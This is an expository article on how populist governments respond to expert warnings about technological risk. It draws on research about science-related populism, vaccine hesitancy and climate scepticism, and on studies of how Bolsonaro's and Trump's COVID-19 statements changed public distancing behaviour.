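# How populist governments handle expert warnings about technological risk

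## What populism, expertise and technological risk mean here

Populism is the view that politics is a struggle between a good, unified people and a corrupt elite, and that the people's will should prevail. Leaders who campaign on that view have recently governed Brazil, Hungary, India, Mexico and the United States, among others. *Populist Leaders and the Economy* (Funke, Schularick and Trebesch, 2022) covers 60 countries that produce over 95% of the world's output. At the end of 2018, populists ran 16 of them, a higher share than in any year since 1900.

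All governments receive expert warnings, which are public claims by people with recognized knowledge that something may cause serious harm, usually with a recommended response. Some concern technological risk, the chance that things people have built will cause serious harm because they fail, have bad side effects or are misused. Expert warnings are awkward for populist governments because they come from a small and highly educated group, following them often requires ordinary people to give something up, and most voters cannot check them. Whether populists handle these warnings worse than other governments, or only differently, depends a good deal on who counts as a populist and which part of the warning they reject.

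### Ideas, style or strategy

The political scientist Cas Mudde proposed the usual definition of populism in 2004. According to *Populists in Power Around the World* (2018), a survey of populist governments by the think tank the Tony Blair Institute, he described populism as a "thin" ideology that sets a pure people against a corrupt elite and holds that politics should express the people's will. It is thin because it consists only of these two ideas and, unlike communism or liberalism, includes no view on how to organize the economy. Pluralists, by contrast, accept that society contains many groups with legitimate and conflicting interests.

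If the right policy is whatever the common sense of the people recommends, as populism implies, a scientific study is not grounds for overturning it. Some people apply this reasoning to science as a whole, an attitude researchers call science-related populism. But populists are not by definition hostile to experts as such. The Social Credit movement in Canada, which was populist by most accounts, wanted the people to choose the goals and experts to then work out how to achieve them.

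Other researchers define populism by how politicians behave. Mudde and Rovira Kaltwasser describe one such approach, popular in communication studies and the media, that treats populism as a "folkloric" style. The politician ignores the dress code, speaks rudely and so appears as a brave outsider who stands with the people. A third group of scholars defines populism as a strategy for winning and holding power, in which a leader mobilizes a mass following directly, with little party organization in between. The Tony Blair Institute's *High Tide?* (2020) notes that the political scientist Paul Kenny used this definition to compile a list of populist leaders.

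The choice of definition affects how we interpret a government's response to a warning. A president who mocks professors at rallies but quietly follows their advice is a populist in style, and perhaps only in style. One who dismisses a health official for becoming too popular may be protecting a personal hold on supporters, regardless of what either of them thinks about elites. The definition by ideas has become the most common, partly because it is easy to apply across countries. Jung, Chatterlev and colleagues (2025), in *Populism Meets AI*, observe that scholars who prefer rival definitions also treat talk of the people against the elite as a distinctive feature of populism. Dar (2026), however, compares Tony Blair and Emmanuel Macron with Jeremy Corbyn and Jean-Luc Mélenchon in *Who is a populist?* and argues that conflict with dominant elites, not ideas alone, makes someone a populist.

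### How researchers decide who is a populist

Researchers call a national government populist when they classify the person or party leading it as populist, which they do in roughly three ways.

One way to measure populism is holistic grading, in which a trained coder reads a whole speech and scores it from 0 (little or no populism) to 2 (strong populism throughout), after studying model speeches with known scores. The model speeches include ones by Tony Blair and George Bush at 0, Barack Obama at 0.3, Sarah Palin at 1.5 and the Bolivian president Evo Morales at 2, according to Jung and colleagues. *Global Populism Database*, by Hawkins, Aguilar and colleagues, covers 1,240 speeches by 241 presidents and prime ministers from 74 countries, and Team Populism, the research network behind it, has since released a larger version. The method places leaders on a scale instead of giving a yes or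 no, and a leader's score can change between terms. It is slow because the coders must know the language and the politics. Jung and colleagues gave the same training material to large language models and found that the best of them graded about as well as human experts, although most models pushed extreme scores toward the middle.

Expert surveys are quicker. In the Chapel Hill Expert Survey, 421 political scientists rated 277 European parties, and in the Global Party Survey, 1,861 experts rated 1,051 parties in 163 countries. But experts on one country tend to rate its parties against each other rather than against parties worldwide, and may have decided long ago which ones are populist. Even so, survey ratings can match what politicians say. In *PopBERT. Detecting populism and its host ideologies in the German Bundestag* (2023), a language model's scores for parliamentary speeches had a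 correlation with the Chapel Hill ratings of the same parties of 0.90 for anti-elitism and 0.75 for people-centrism.

The remaining way is to compile a list, usually from the judgments of scholars who have already studied the cases. Funke and colleagues collected 770 books, chapters and articles on populism, searched them for the names of 1,482 national leaders since 1900, and kept only the 51 clear cases. The PopuList is a similar list of European parties, compiled by academics and journalists. A list can differ from what a party's own words would suggest. In *Synthetically generated text for supervised text analysis* (2023), the amount of populism in a party's manifestos poorly predicted whether the PopuList included it, scoring 0.63 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect prediction. This may be because parties write manifestos largely for other politicians. Some researchers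 hedge by combining sources. Pew Research Center's *Classifying parties as populist* counts a party as populist when two of three measures agree, and Britain's Brexit Party met only one.

The methods agree on many prominent cases. Both the list by Funke and colleagues and the Tony Blair Institute's 2020 list include Donald Trump, Jair Bolsonaro of Brazil, Andrés Manuel López Obrador of Mexico, Narendra Modi of India and Viktor Orbán of Hungary. The methods agree less about other leaders.

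The Tony Blair Institute included Joko Widodo, president of Indonesia from 2014 to 2024, in its first list of populist leaders in 2018, but later removed him. It reasoned that his rise as a charismatic outsider met some definitions of populism, but that his open commitment to pluralism ruled him out under a definition based on ideas. Funke and colleagues, who also say they use Mudde's definition, classify him as a left-wing populist.

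The institute also dropped Vladimir Putin from its later list, but for different reasons. He took up populist themes only after years in power, by which time Russian democracy had already eroded. Funke and colleagues leave him out too, because he seldom attacks elites. In *Putin*, March (2023) analyzed his main speeches from 1999 to 2023 and concluded that he is not substantively a populist, since his central subject is the state and not the people. However, *How populists governed the COVID-19 pandemic* (Panizza, Szirka and colleagues, 2025) counts Russia among its six populist governments.

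Funke and colleagues classify Boris Johnson, who led Britain through most of the pandemic, as a right-wing populist. He is not on the institute's list, which runs to the end of 2019, five months after he took office.

So two studies of "populist governments and COVID-19" may cover partly different governments. With only a dozen or two populists in office at any time, reclassifying Russia, Indonesia or Britain can shift an average, and readers need to know how a study classified governments to interpret its results.

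### Host ideology

Because populism is thin, a populist government needs other beliefs to decide what to do about taxes, hospitals or power stations. Stanley, a political scientist, argues that in practice populism is always combined with an established, fuller ideology, which researchers call the host ideology. It may be socialism, nationalism or even free-market economics, which has a long history of being paired with populism in Latin America and Eastern Europe.

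The host ideology determines who "the people" are and who has wronged them. According to Funke and colleagues, left-wing populists attack banks, multinational companies and the rich, and want the state to intervene. Right-wing populists attack minorities, foreigners and the politicians who supposedly protect them, and often, though not always, favor low taxes and light regulation. If scientists warn about an industrial chemical and recommend strict rules for its makers, a free-market populist objects to the rules themselves, and doubting the danger is a convenient way to avoid them. A left-wing populist can use the same warning as further proof that big companies profit at the people's expense. But if scientists recommend a fuel tax, which takes a larger share of income from poor households than from rich ones, the left-wing populist also has a reason to resist.

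*Populist governance and populism's host ideology in the fight against COVID-19* (Panizza and Sazo, 2026) compares Bolsonaro, a radical right-wing populist, with López Obrador, a left-wing one. Both took office shortly before the pandemic and led large federal countries with many informal workers. Both resisted strict lockdowns, but they justified this differently. Bolsonaro presented restrictions as an attack on freedom, hard work and self-reliance, and directed his supporters' anger at the governors and judges who imposed them. López Obrador described *el pueblo bueno*, the good people, as poor, honest and sensible enough to look after their health without compulsion.

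Brazil's right-wing government and Mexico's left-wing one had similar lockdown policies, which is weaker support for the influence of host ideology than one might have expected. Panizza and Sazo point to the two countries' economies, since a long lockdown is hard for any president where millions of people live on what they earn that day. Brazil's government even spent much more on welfare during the pandemic than Mexico's. This was largely because the Brazilian Congress raised the main cash transfer from the 200 reais that the government had proposed to 600, while López Obrador held to what he called republican austerity. Panizza and colleagues similarly concluded from their six countries that populism explains these governments' politics better than their policies. Populism alone is therefore a rather weak guide to how a government will respond to a warning. Host ideology is a better guide,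 but the budget, the legislature and the labor market can override both.

### The parts of a warning

An expert warning usually reaches the public as one message, but it has five parts: a hazard, its probability, the evidence for both, a recommended action, and a burden that someone will have to bear.

The advice that many epidemiologists gave in March 2020 is an example. The hazard was a virus that could kill a great many people and overwhelm hospitals. The probability was a set of estimates, such as how many people would catch the virus if nobody changed their behavior and what share of them would die. The evidence came from the first hospitals to fill up, in China and Italy, and from models that used their data. The recommended action was to close businesses and keep people at home. The cost would fall mainly on people who could not earn a living from home, which experts often left unsaid.

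Experts can settle most of the questions in the first three parts, but only some of those in the last two. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an industrial process has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an accident that would kill 100,000 people. The expected toll is 100 deaths a year. A safety rule that halved the chance and cost $1 billion a year would prevent 50 expected deaths a year, at $20 million each. Engineers and economists can supply all of these figures, but they can't tell from the figures alone whether the country should adopt the rule. Someone has to decide whether $20 million is too much to pay to save a life, and whether one accident that kills 100,000 people is worse than the same number of deaths spread over a thousand years. Many people feel that it is, and no measurement can prove them wrong. It surely also matters whether the $1 billion comes out of the owners' profits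 or the wages of people who gain nothing from the process.

Bolsonaro pressed this last question. Panizza and Sazo quote him asking what would become of Brazil's 40 million informal workers, the people who collected cans in the street or sold biscuits on the beach. The question was politically convenient but also fair, and an epidemiologist has no special authority to answer it. Panizza and Sazo grant that decisions about the pandemic were rightly political, because they involved hard trade-offs.

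A government can therefore accept everything the experts know and refuse what they recommend without denying any science. In practice, rejecting the recommendations and disputing the findings go together. Bolsonaro also disputed that the illness was serious, and any leader who dislikes the remedy has a motive to dispute the hazard. Experts blur the distinction too when they present a recommendation as though it followed from the data alone. Leaders with different policies can all claim to be following the science, as López Obrador did while keeping restrictions light.

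The division is not perfectly clean, because values also enter the early parts of a warning. A scientist has to decide how much evidence is enough to raise the alarm, and that depends on whether a false alarm or a missed disaster seems worse. Philosophers of science call this the problem of inductive risk. Still, choosing a threshold for evidence is very different from choosing who should lose their income.

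### Why COVID-19, climate change and vaccines

Most research on how populists treat expert warnings concerns COVID-19, climate change and vaccination, largely for practical reasons. Nearly every government faced COVID-19 within a few months, when an unusual number of populists were in office. The pandemic also left good records, including the Oxford COVID-19 Government Response Tracker's comparable data on each country's containment measures. Climate scientists have repeated much the same warning for decades, so parties have had time to take positions and legislators have had time to vote on them. Health agencies count vaccinations every year, so researchers can compare uptake with election results. Of the three subjects, only vaccines are a technology in the ordinary sense, and most of the alarm about them comes from outside the profession. Experts judge the risks of approved vaccines to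 be small, and much smaller than those of the diseases they prevent. A populist who plays up the dangers of a vaccine is therefore rejecting expert opinion, as is one who plays down the dangers of climate change.

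## How experts come to be treated as an elite

Most people think well of scientists. Cologna, Mede and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries*, surveyed 71,922 people and found an average trust score of 3.62 on a scale from 1 to 5. No country had a low average. About 78% of respondents thought scientists were qualified to do important research, and 57% thought most scientists were honest. Populist leaders still attack scientists. López Obrador accused a "mafia" of scientists of wasting public money on travel to conferences, and Trump has claimed to have a "natural instinct for science" that he trusted over the evidence.

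Niels Mede and Mike Schäfer, communication researchers at the University of Zurich, give the most detailed account of how populists come to count scientists as part of the elite, alongside politicians and bankers.

### Mede and Schäfer's model

In *Science-related populism*, Mede and Schäfer (2020) start from political populism, in which the people and the elite fight over sovereignty, the right to the final say in collective decisions. Science mainly produces knowledge, so they work out what the same fight looks like when it is over knowledge.

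In the populist view, the people are those who rely on common sense, daily experience and gut feeling. They supposedly all share this common sense, which makes them a single group, and relying on it is a virtue because it comes from real life. The opposing group is an academic elite of universities, research institutes and individual experts. Academics constantly disagree with each other, but from outside they can look like one body that sets its own agenda and approves its own publications. Normal scientific habits can add to the distrust, because hedged answers seem evasive and experiments seem to ignore how people actually live.

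Science-related populists think that two rights belong to the people and that the academic elite has usurped them. The first, decision-making sovereignty, is the right to decide what scientists study, how they study it and who pays. Bolsonaro claimed this right for taxpayers when he said that research should bring them an immediate return. Shortly afterwards, his education ministry cut the budgets of public universities. The second, truth-speaking sovereignty, is the right to say what counts as true, whether about crime by immigrants or the effects of global warming.

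Decision-making sovereignty covers research but not most public policy. Someone who believes epidemiologists about a virus but thinks elected politicians should decide whether to close schools is not a science-related populist by this definition.

There are also two different ways to dispute what is true. Mede and Schäfer describe a study of right-wing Finnish websites whose writers and readers accepted the scientific method but thought that corrupt researchers had betrayed it. They wanted "counterknowledge", meaning research by other authorities they considered honest. On a Canadian radio talk show, firsthand experience counted for more than academic studies. A warning from a scientist they wouldn't expect to give one might persuade the Finnish readers, but it would probably do little for the Canadian listeners, who doubt the scientific method itself.

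### What surveys find

Mede, Schäfer and a colleague built the SciPop Scale to measure these attitudes. It is a questionnaire of eight statements, two for each part of the model, and people rate each one from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The wording below comes from *Perceptions of science, science communication, and climate change attitudes in 68 countries*, which documents the survey that Cologna and colleagues analyzed.

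| Part of the model | Sample statement |
|---|---|
| The virtuous people | "Ordinary people are of good and honest character" |
| The academic elite | "Scientists are in cahoots with politicians and businesses" |
| Decision-making sovereignty | "Ordinary people should have influence on the work of scientists" |
| Truth-speaking sovereignty | "Our society should rely more on common sense than on scientific studies" |

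Researchers usually average each pair of statements and take the lowest of the four averages as the person's score, on the reasoning that science-related populism requires all four beliefs at once. Someone who fully agrees with six statements but fully rejects both statements about corrupt scientists therefore scores 1, although the plain average of all eight answers would be 4.

Few people hold all four views. In *Who supports science-related populism?* (2022), Mede, Schäfer and colleagues report on a 2019 telephone survey of 1,050 people in Switzerland. The average score was 2.22. Only 2.8% scored 4 or more, and 55.1% scored 2 or less. When they applied the same strict scoring to German data on political populism, the average was 2.98. The countries differ, but the gap suggests that people resent scientists much less than they resent politicians.

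Single beliefs are much more common than the full set. The Swiss respondents slightly agreed, on average, that ordinary people are virtuous (3.29) and that common sense should outrank studies (3.16), and slightly disagreed that scientists are corrupt (2.77). Science-related populists tended to know fewer scientists and did worse on a short science quiz, yet they reported more interest in science than other people did. University graduates and people who left after compulsory school both scored lower on science-related populism than those in between. People on the left scored a little lower than those in the center.

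It is unclear whether these attitudes lower trust in scientists. Cologna and colleagues found that people who held them tended to trust scientists less across the 68 countries. Yang and Ma (2026), in *The Fragility of Global Comparisons of Perceived Scientist Trustworthiness*, reanalyzed the data because people in different countries seem to interpret the trust questions differently. After they adjusted for this, the association nearly disappeared, with a coefficient of 0.003. But the adjustment worked only for ratings of scientists' competence and openness, so they had to leave out honesty and concern for others, the qualities populists mostly attack. Like the original model, theirs also controlled for people's trust in the scientific method and willingness to follow scientific advice. Both are so close to trust in scientists that controlling for them may leave little for populism to explain.

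*Assessing the SciPop Scale across 68 Countries/Regions* found the scale reliable, but of limited use for comparing countries unless researchers first make statistical adjustments. Results from within a single country are safer to rely on than any international ranking.

### Does the concept lump too much together?

A Catholic who objects to embryo research, a tobacco company that pays for friendly studies and a mother who distrusts her doctor oppose science for very different reasons. Krämer (2021) accepts that some opposition to science is populist but warns against applying the label to opposition that is not, or that concerns science in a different way. He also warns against defining populist opposition so narrowly that the definition excludes much present-day criticism of science.

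In *Populism against science*, Ferey (2020) worries that if commentators treat populism and distrust of science as the same thing, they can attribute the election of Trump or Bolsonaro to voters' errors of judgment and stop asking about inequality, poverty or the professionalization of politics.

Mede and Schäfer had already written that they did not intend an umbrella term. They exclude ethical concerns about biotechnology, religious objections and research that companies commission to cast doubt on inconvenient findings. A tobacco company that sows doubt does not fit their definition because it does not want to give authority to ordinary people. The strict scoring also keeps the term narrow by screening out people who hold only one or two of the beliefs.

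This addresses the criticism that the concept is stretched, but it raises Krämer's other worry. A concept that fits 2.8% of the Swiss cannot explain much public resistance to expert warnings by itself. The four beliefs also do not all appeal to the same people. In the Swiss survey, older respondents were more inclined than younger ones to put common sense above studies, and less inclined to want a say in research. *Assessing the SciPop Scale* also found that a simple average predicted related attitudes better than the strict score did. Asking which of the four beliefs a politician is appealing to therefore seems more useful than asking whether the voters are science-related populists.

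### Why the same reasoning can reject a warning or amplify it

Mede and Schäfer borrow the idea of a "heartland", an imagined earlier world in which life was orderly and people managed their own affairs. In their version, science disturbs this world with unnatural inventions such as gene editing, apocalyptic forecasts such as those of climate science, and rules about what to eat or how to travel. A person attached to the heartland can therefore resent a technology, a warning about it, or the rules that follow from the warning.

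How populists receive a warning may depend on who is blamed for the danger and whom the remedy would restrict. If the culprit is a big company or a government office, the danger fits what populists already believe about elites, and they may insist on it even when most experts judge it small. Some populists, for example, take up warnings about AI, which is developed by rich companies. If the remedy restricts ordinary people, the danger looks like an excuse for the restriction, and populists have a reason to doubt it.

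Vaccines bring out both reactions, because companies sell them and governments sometimes require them. *The Demand and Supply of Pandemic Populism* (Zulianello and Guasti, 2023) cites a Polish study in which opponents of vaccination saw drug companies, "corrupt doctors" and manipulated knowledge as symbols of the establishment. Such people reject experts' warnings about measles and spread warnings about the vaccine.

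Italy's Five Star Movement shows how a party can move between these positions. The comedian Beppe Grillo co-founded it in 2009 as a revolt against the whole political class. Some of its members of parliament proposed a bill that linked vaccines to illnesses including cancer and autism. In 2017, during a measles outbreak, a center-left government made ten vaccinations compulsory for schoolchildren. Five Star opposed this, saying it preferred persuasion. By then the party's official objection was to compulsion, so it did not have to address whether vaccines were safe.

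Five Star entered government in 2018 with the League, a right-wing populist party. The new health minister, from Five Star, let parents declare their children vaccinated without a doctor's certificate, and the Senate voted to delay the school requirement. After doctors and school heads protested, the coalition dropped the delay, and the 2017 law stayed in force. In 2020, Five Star was the largest party in the government that imposed Europe's first national lockdown. Its voters may have made this easier. According to research that Zulianello and Guasti review, they tended to put health before the economy during the pandemic, while League voters tended to put the economy first. Both parties were hostile to elites, so that hostility alone cannot explain the difference.

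Genetically modified crops are a simpler case of amplification. In 2016 the US National Academies of Sciences found no substantiated evidence that foods from the crops then on sale were riskier to health than conventional foods. Hungary's constitution, which Orbán's party passed in 2011, nevertheless commits the country to farming free of genetically modified organisms as a way of protecting people's health. The warning suited a nationalist government well because the crops came largely from foreign corporations and the ban required no change that shoppers would notice. But Hungary had first banned a genetically modified maize in 2005, under a Socialist-led government and with the other parties' support, so the policy did not originate with populism.

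An elite can be to blame for a risk while ordinary people would bear the burden of the remedy, as when the culprits are oil companies but the remedy is a fuel tax. A populist government's response then depends largely on its host ideology, the broader ideology, such as socialism or nationalism, that its populism is combined with.

### Populism and vaccine hesitancy

The best-known evidence linking populism and vaccine hesitancy comes from comparing countries. Zulianello and Guasti discuss a 2019 study by Jonathan Kennedy of 14 Western European countries. Where populist parties had won a larger share of the vote, more people tended to think vaccines were unimportant, with a correlation of about 0.79. That is very strong for social science, but with only 14 countries, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.45 to 0.93.

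Even a perfect correlation across countries between populist vote share and vaccine doubt would not show that populist voters doubt vaccines. Suppose, with invented numbers, that populists win 10% of the vote in one country and 40% in another, and that 5% and 20% of people there doubt vaccines. The doubters in the second country could all be people who no longer vote. A series of health scandals might have produced both the populist vote and the doubt, without either causing the other.

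Surveys of individuals help with this problem, and their results mostly agree. Among the studies that Zulianello and Guasti review, Australians with stronger populist views were less likely to support vaccination, and Italians with a populist outlook were more likely to refuse vaccines, even after the researchers accounted for other factors. For *Do Populists Listen to Expertise?*, Peresman, Larsen and colleagues (2025) surveyed over 7,500 people in five countries and found that populists were less willing to accept expert advice in general.

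A German study in the same review is more informative about the mechanism. It found that people with populist attitudes opposed compulsory COVID-19 vaccination because they were skeptical of science. Left-right position had no direct effect, but the combination of right-wing and populist attitudes did. Some opponents may have been willing to get vaccinated themselves, since the question was about compulsion.

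Other influences are hard to separate from populism. Stecula and Pickup found that people who consumed more conservative media were more likely to believe conspiracy theories about COVID-19, whether or not they held populist attitudes. Norwegian researchers found a link between right-wing ideology and vaccine hesitancy that remained after they controlled for many other factors. Populist attitudes do seem to go with vaccine hesitancy, among individuals as well as between countries, but surveys taken at one moment cannot show how much of that hesitancy they cause.

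*The legitimacy of science and the populist backlash* (Zapp, 2022) examined attitudes toward science across countries from 2005 to 2020. Public support for science had risen for decades before it dropped, and populism consistently predicted the decline. The pandemic is less likely to have produced the whole pattern, since most of those years came before it.

### Why right-wing populists oppose climate policy

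In 2018 the political scientist Matthew Lockwood compared two explanations of why right-wing populist parties and their supporters tend to be hostile to climate policy. The first is that these parties draw support from people who have lost out from globalization and new technology. To a laid-off factory worker who now drives to a worse job, a fuel tax is another loss imposed from above. The second explanation is ideological. Right-wing populists set the nation's people against a cosmopolitan elite, and climate policy, with its international treaties and scientific panels, is a convenient symbol of that elite. This explanation can account for hostility even among voters who lose no money to climate policy.

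The economic explanation has some support. France's yellow vest protests began in 2018 over a planned fuel tax increase, which the government then abandoned. But people can oppose a tax they cannot afford without denying that the planet is warming, and most right-wing populist voters do not work in coal, oil or heavy industry. Lockwood found the ideological explanation more convincing, and it better accounts for doubts about the science itself.

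In *From populism to climate scepticism*, Huber, Greussing and Eberl (2022) propose two ways populist attitudes could lead to doubts about climate change. People who distrust political institutions may doubt a problem that those institutions would have to manage, and people who distrust scientists may doubt the findings directly. People don't have to be poor to have either kind of distrust, but a government that has let a region decline has given its residents a reason for it. Economic grievance may therefore work partly through ideology, which makes it hard to test the economic and ideological explanations against each other.

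The link between ideology and trust in scientists also varies by country. Cologna and colleagues found that right-leaning people trust scientists less in several European and North American countries, but in 41 of their 68 countries they found no credible link between left-right position and trust. In parts of Eastern Europe, Southeast Asia and Africa, right-leaning people trusted scientists more. They suggest that political leaders' attitudes may explain these differences better than voters' own orientation. They asked about scientists in general, so their results are only indirect evidence about climate, but the results fit the view that people learn hostility from parties.

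### The case for the populist complaint

Experts get things wrong, sometimes while sounding sure. Early in 2020, health officials in several countries told the public not to wear masks, and within months many of them recommended or required masks. In 1998 *The Lancet*, a leading medical journal, published a paper by the British doctor Andrew Wakefield and colleagues that suggested a link between autism and the combined vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella. A lawyer preparing to sue the manufacturers had been paying him. The journal took 12 years to retract the paper. Some groups have older reasons for suspicion. Cologna and colleagues acknowledge that low trust can be warranted, citing unethical experiments on non-white people.

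Experts also present value choices as if they were findings. In the interview *Populism, Science and Public Discourse* (2023), Mede says it is important for scientists to keep their evidence separate from the opinions they hold as citizens. He borrows the term "stealth issue advocacy" for mixing the two, and says the pandemic showed how badly parts of the public can react to it. He also criticizes scientists who hand down conclusions, because they miss legitimate concerns and invite the backlash he studies.

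Experts also have interests of their own. They compete for grants and attention, usually at public expense, and they do not always study what the public wants. Respondents to the 68-country survey thought that science gave too little priority to reducing poverty and too much to military technology. Only 42% believed that scientists pay attention to other people's views. Given those answers, it is reasonable for the public to want some say in research, and Mede acknowledges that a vocal public can be a healthy check on science. He objects to replacing scientific methods with gut feeling, though he admits that the line between the two is blurry.

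*Green Populism* argues that populists have weakened the divide between science and politics in ways that are often alarming but could lead to a better arrangement between experts and democracy. Collins and Evans (2019) take the opposing side in *Populism and science*. They defend science because, in their view, it sustains values that democracy needs and is one of the checks on government, but they don't claim that it offers a superior truth. On this view, a leader who brings scientists under political control removes a limit on the leader's own power, whatever the scientists' faults.

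The complaint against experts is stronger about goals and burdens than about facts. A journalist and other researchers, not common sense, exposed the problems with Wakefield's paper. The journalist investigated his conduct, and the researchers studied very large numbers of children and found no link between the MMR vaccine and autism. Conflicts of interest are a real problem, but they are also easy to allege. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, gave them as his reason for dismissing the government's entire vaccine committee in 2025. An expert's financial interest is a good reason to check the work, but usually only other experts can check it.

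## How leaders play down a danger, and what their words do

A leader can dismiss a warning by attacking only part of it. Trump and Bolsonaro attacked whichever part suited them, and their statements on COVID-19 and the environment make five types of claim: the danger is invented, it is exaggerated, the remedy is worse than the danger, the people who warn are profiting, or a foreign rival gains. Each type implies something different about the expert, and some are much easier to refute than others.

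### Five ways to dismiss a warning

The bluntest claim is that there is no danger. On March 10, 2020, Bolsonaro called the COVID-19 crisis mainly "a fantasy from the media", according to *Words can hurt* (Argentieri Mariani, Gagete-Miranda and Rettl, 2020). In late February, Trump had spoken of the Democrats' "new hoax". *Ironic effects of political ideology and increased risk-taking in Ohio drivers* cites the remark as a description of the pandemic, but Trump said afterward that he had meant the Democrats' criticism of his response. He has since used the word "hoax" in posts about AI. Anyone who thinks a pandemic is invented must also believe that experts in nearly every country are lying or have been fooled. Events can also disprove this claim faster than any of the others.

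Calling a danger exaggerated is safer than denying it, because it concedes that the danger exists. Bolsonaro did this in a national broadcast on March 24, 2020, which Ajzenman, Cavalcanti and Da Mata translate in *More than Words* (2021). He said that 90% of infected people would have no symptoms, that Italy had suffered because its population was old and its climate different, and that a former athlete like him would get at most "a little cold". This argument implies that experts are honest but have lost all sense of proportion. Bolsonaro thanked doctors, praised his health minister and blamed the press for the hysteria. The risk of death did rise steeply with age, and this partial truth made his speech harder to rebut.

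Two days earlier Trump had tweeted: "WE CANNOT LET THE CURE BE WORSE THAN THE PROBLEM ITSELF". Bolsonaro made the same argument when he said that unemployment was worse than COVID-19, according to *The COVID-19 Vaccination Strategy in Brazil*. In an address on March 31, he supported it by quoting the head of the World Health Organization, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, on people who must work each day for their daily bread. Tedros, however, had been urging governments to support such people while restrictions lasted. Studies of the virus cannot refute this argument, because accepting it does not require listeners to doubt what epidemiologists say about the virus, only how well they understand what it takes to earn a living.

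The remaining two types concern motives. On October 30, 2020, Trump told a rally in Michigan that doctors got more money if someone died of COVID-19. In fact Medicare, the public insurance program for older Americans, paid hospitals 20% extra for treating COVID-19 patients, whether or not the patients died. Trump's claim implied that doctors across the country were falsifying death certificates for pay. Bolsonaro made a similar accusation in July 2019, when satellite data from Brazil's space research institute showed deforestation in the Amazon rising. He suggested that the institute's director was working for some nongovernmental organization. Such an accusation lets a leader dismiss data without having to show that it is wrong.

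On November 6, 2012, Trump tweeted that the Chinese had created the concept of global warming to make American manufacturing uncompetitive. He later said he had been joking. When he announced on June 1, 2017, that the United States would leave the Paris climate agreement, he made a milder claim, that the agreement was less about the climate than about other countries gaining a financial advantage. The tweet implied that climate scientists were agents or dupes of China. In the speech, he left open that they might be right about the temperature and argued only that the remedy was a bad deal. That is a reasonable subject for debate, since a country that cuts emissions bears the cost itself and shares the benefit with everyone.

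These claims do not fit together well. An invented disease needs no cure, so it makes little sense to say that the cure is worse than the disease. But leaders rarely present the claims together, and Bolsonaro moved between positions within weeks. On March 6, 2020, he told Brazilians to follow the experts' recommendations strictly. On March 12 he said his supporters should rethink the demonstrations they had planned for March 15, but he then joined one. His broadcast on March 24 was defiant, and the one on March 31 was gentler. Because of these reversals, researchers had dates on which his message changed, which they needed to measure its effect.

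### What Bolsonaro's words did

Political scientists call a signal from a trusted political figure an elite cue. Nobody can observe how supporters would have behaved if the leader had kept quiet, so researchers estimate a cue's effect by comparing places where the leader has many supporters with places where he has few, before and after he speaks. If behavior in the two groups of places followed parallel trends before the speech and diverged just after it, the speech is a plausible cause.

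Ajzenman and colleagues did this with location data from about 60 million Brazilian phones. For each of 3,975 municipalities, a technology company had calculated the daily share of phones that stayed within 450 meters of home. To choose the events, the researchers measured how much front-page space four leading newspapers gave to Bolsonaro's dismissals, and two dates stood out. One was the March 15 demonstration, where he bumped fists and took selfies with supporters while waiting for a COVID-19 test result. The other was the March 24 broadcast, which every television and radio station had to carry. The researchers counted a municipality as pro-government if Bolsonaro's vote share in the first round of the 2018 election was above the median for its state. Using each state's own median matters because governors set most of the restrictions, so comparing friendly states with hostile ones would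 have mixed the effect of the president's words with the effect of the governors' rules.

After the two events, the share of phones at home fell by about 1.1 percentage points in pro-government municipalities relative to the others, and the gap lasted at least a week. The effect was small compared with the national rise in that share, from 25% in February to 53% in early April. In-person card spending rose in pro-government places while online spending did not, which suggests people were going to shops, not just for a walk. The effect appeared mainly in municipalities with a local television broadcaster, active Twitter accounts or many evangelical Christians, who had strongly supported Bolsonaro. Ajzenman and colleagues found no effect after his other official addresses, in which he had not attacked distancing.

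A small change in contact can still matter in an epidemic, because each infection leads to more. In the study's simulation, fitted to Brazil, an event like that of March 15 raised new infections nationwide by 9.2% after ten days. But the simulation assumed a distancing gap of about 2 points, nearly twice the main estimate. The study's direct evidence on infections is thin, since Brazil tested few people and 95% of the daily observations recorded no cases.

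Argentieri Mariani and colleagues looked at infections more closely, though over a shorter period. Among the 215 cities that had a confirmed case between March 8 and March 26, 2020, they compared the 176 that Bolsonaro had won in the 2018 runoff with the 39 he had lost. After March 15, case growth was 18.9% higher in the cities he had won. Because crowds at the demonstrations may have spread the virus, they also looked at cities without a demonstration. The difference there was 14%, though that estimate was much less precise.

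These percentages are uncertain. The average city had only 0.13 cases before the demonstrations, so a handful of positive tests can look like rapid growth. The two groups also began to diverge only three or four days after March 15. Argentieri Mariani and colleagues consider this consistent with an incubation period of 2 to 14 days, but infected people also needed time to become ill enough to seek a test and then to get the result. Their better evidence is the drop in distancing they found in the same phone data that Ajzenman and colleagues used.

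Both studies end by mid-April 2020. Razafindrakoto, Roubaud and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the 'Bolsonaro effect' on the spread of the Covid-19 pandemic*, followed all 5,570 Brazilian municipalities until December 2022. Where Bolsonaro's 2018 vote share was 10 points higher, there were about 24 more COVID-19 deaths per 100,000 people, and about 2% fewer people had completed their vaccinations. The association with deaths held in nearly every quarter of the pandemic. But the study compares levels across municipalities, with no before-and-after comparison, and Razafindrakoto and colleagues say that they show correlation, not cause. The mobility results also depend heavily on statistical adjustment. In the raw data, people in pro-Bolsonaro municipalities had stayed home more, and the result reversed only after adjustment for differences such as age, race and education.

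### What Trump's words did

In the United States, supporters of the two parties began to behave differently almost at once. *Partisanship, health behavior, and policy attitudes* describes a survey from March 20 to 23, 2020, in which Republicans and Democrats already differed in hand-washing and distancing, and demographic and geographic differences did not account for the gap. *The health costs of losing political representation* cites a study of 15 million smartphones that found less distancing in Republican counties, followed by more infections and deaths. Neither result separates Trump's influence from other causes, because he and several conservative television hosts had all been playing down the virus for weeks, and people who trust government less may vote Republican and also dislike lockdowns.

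Trump, like Bolsonaro, was inconsistent about the virus, which makes the effect of his words easier to measure. *Mobility and Elite Cues* (2020) used the changes in his statements and found that people in Republican-leaning counties were more likely to stay home when he took the virus seriously. A leader's influence can therefore increase caution as well as reduce it. The version published two years later, *Objective Facts and Elite Cues* (Bisbee and Lee, 2022), concluded that local case numbers affected distancing more than Trump's tweets did, and that both mattered less as 2020 went on.

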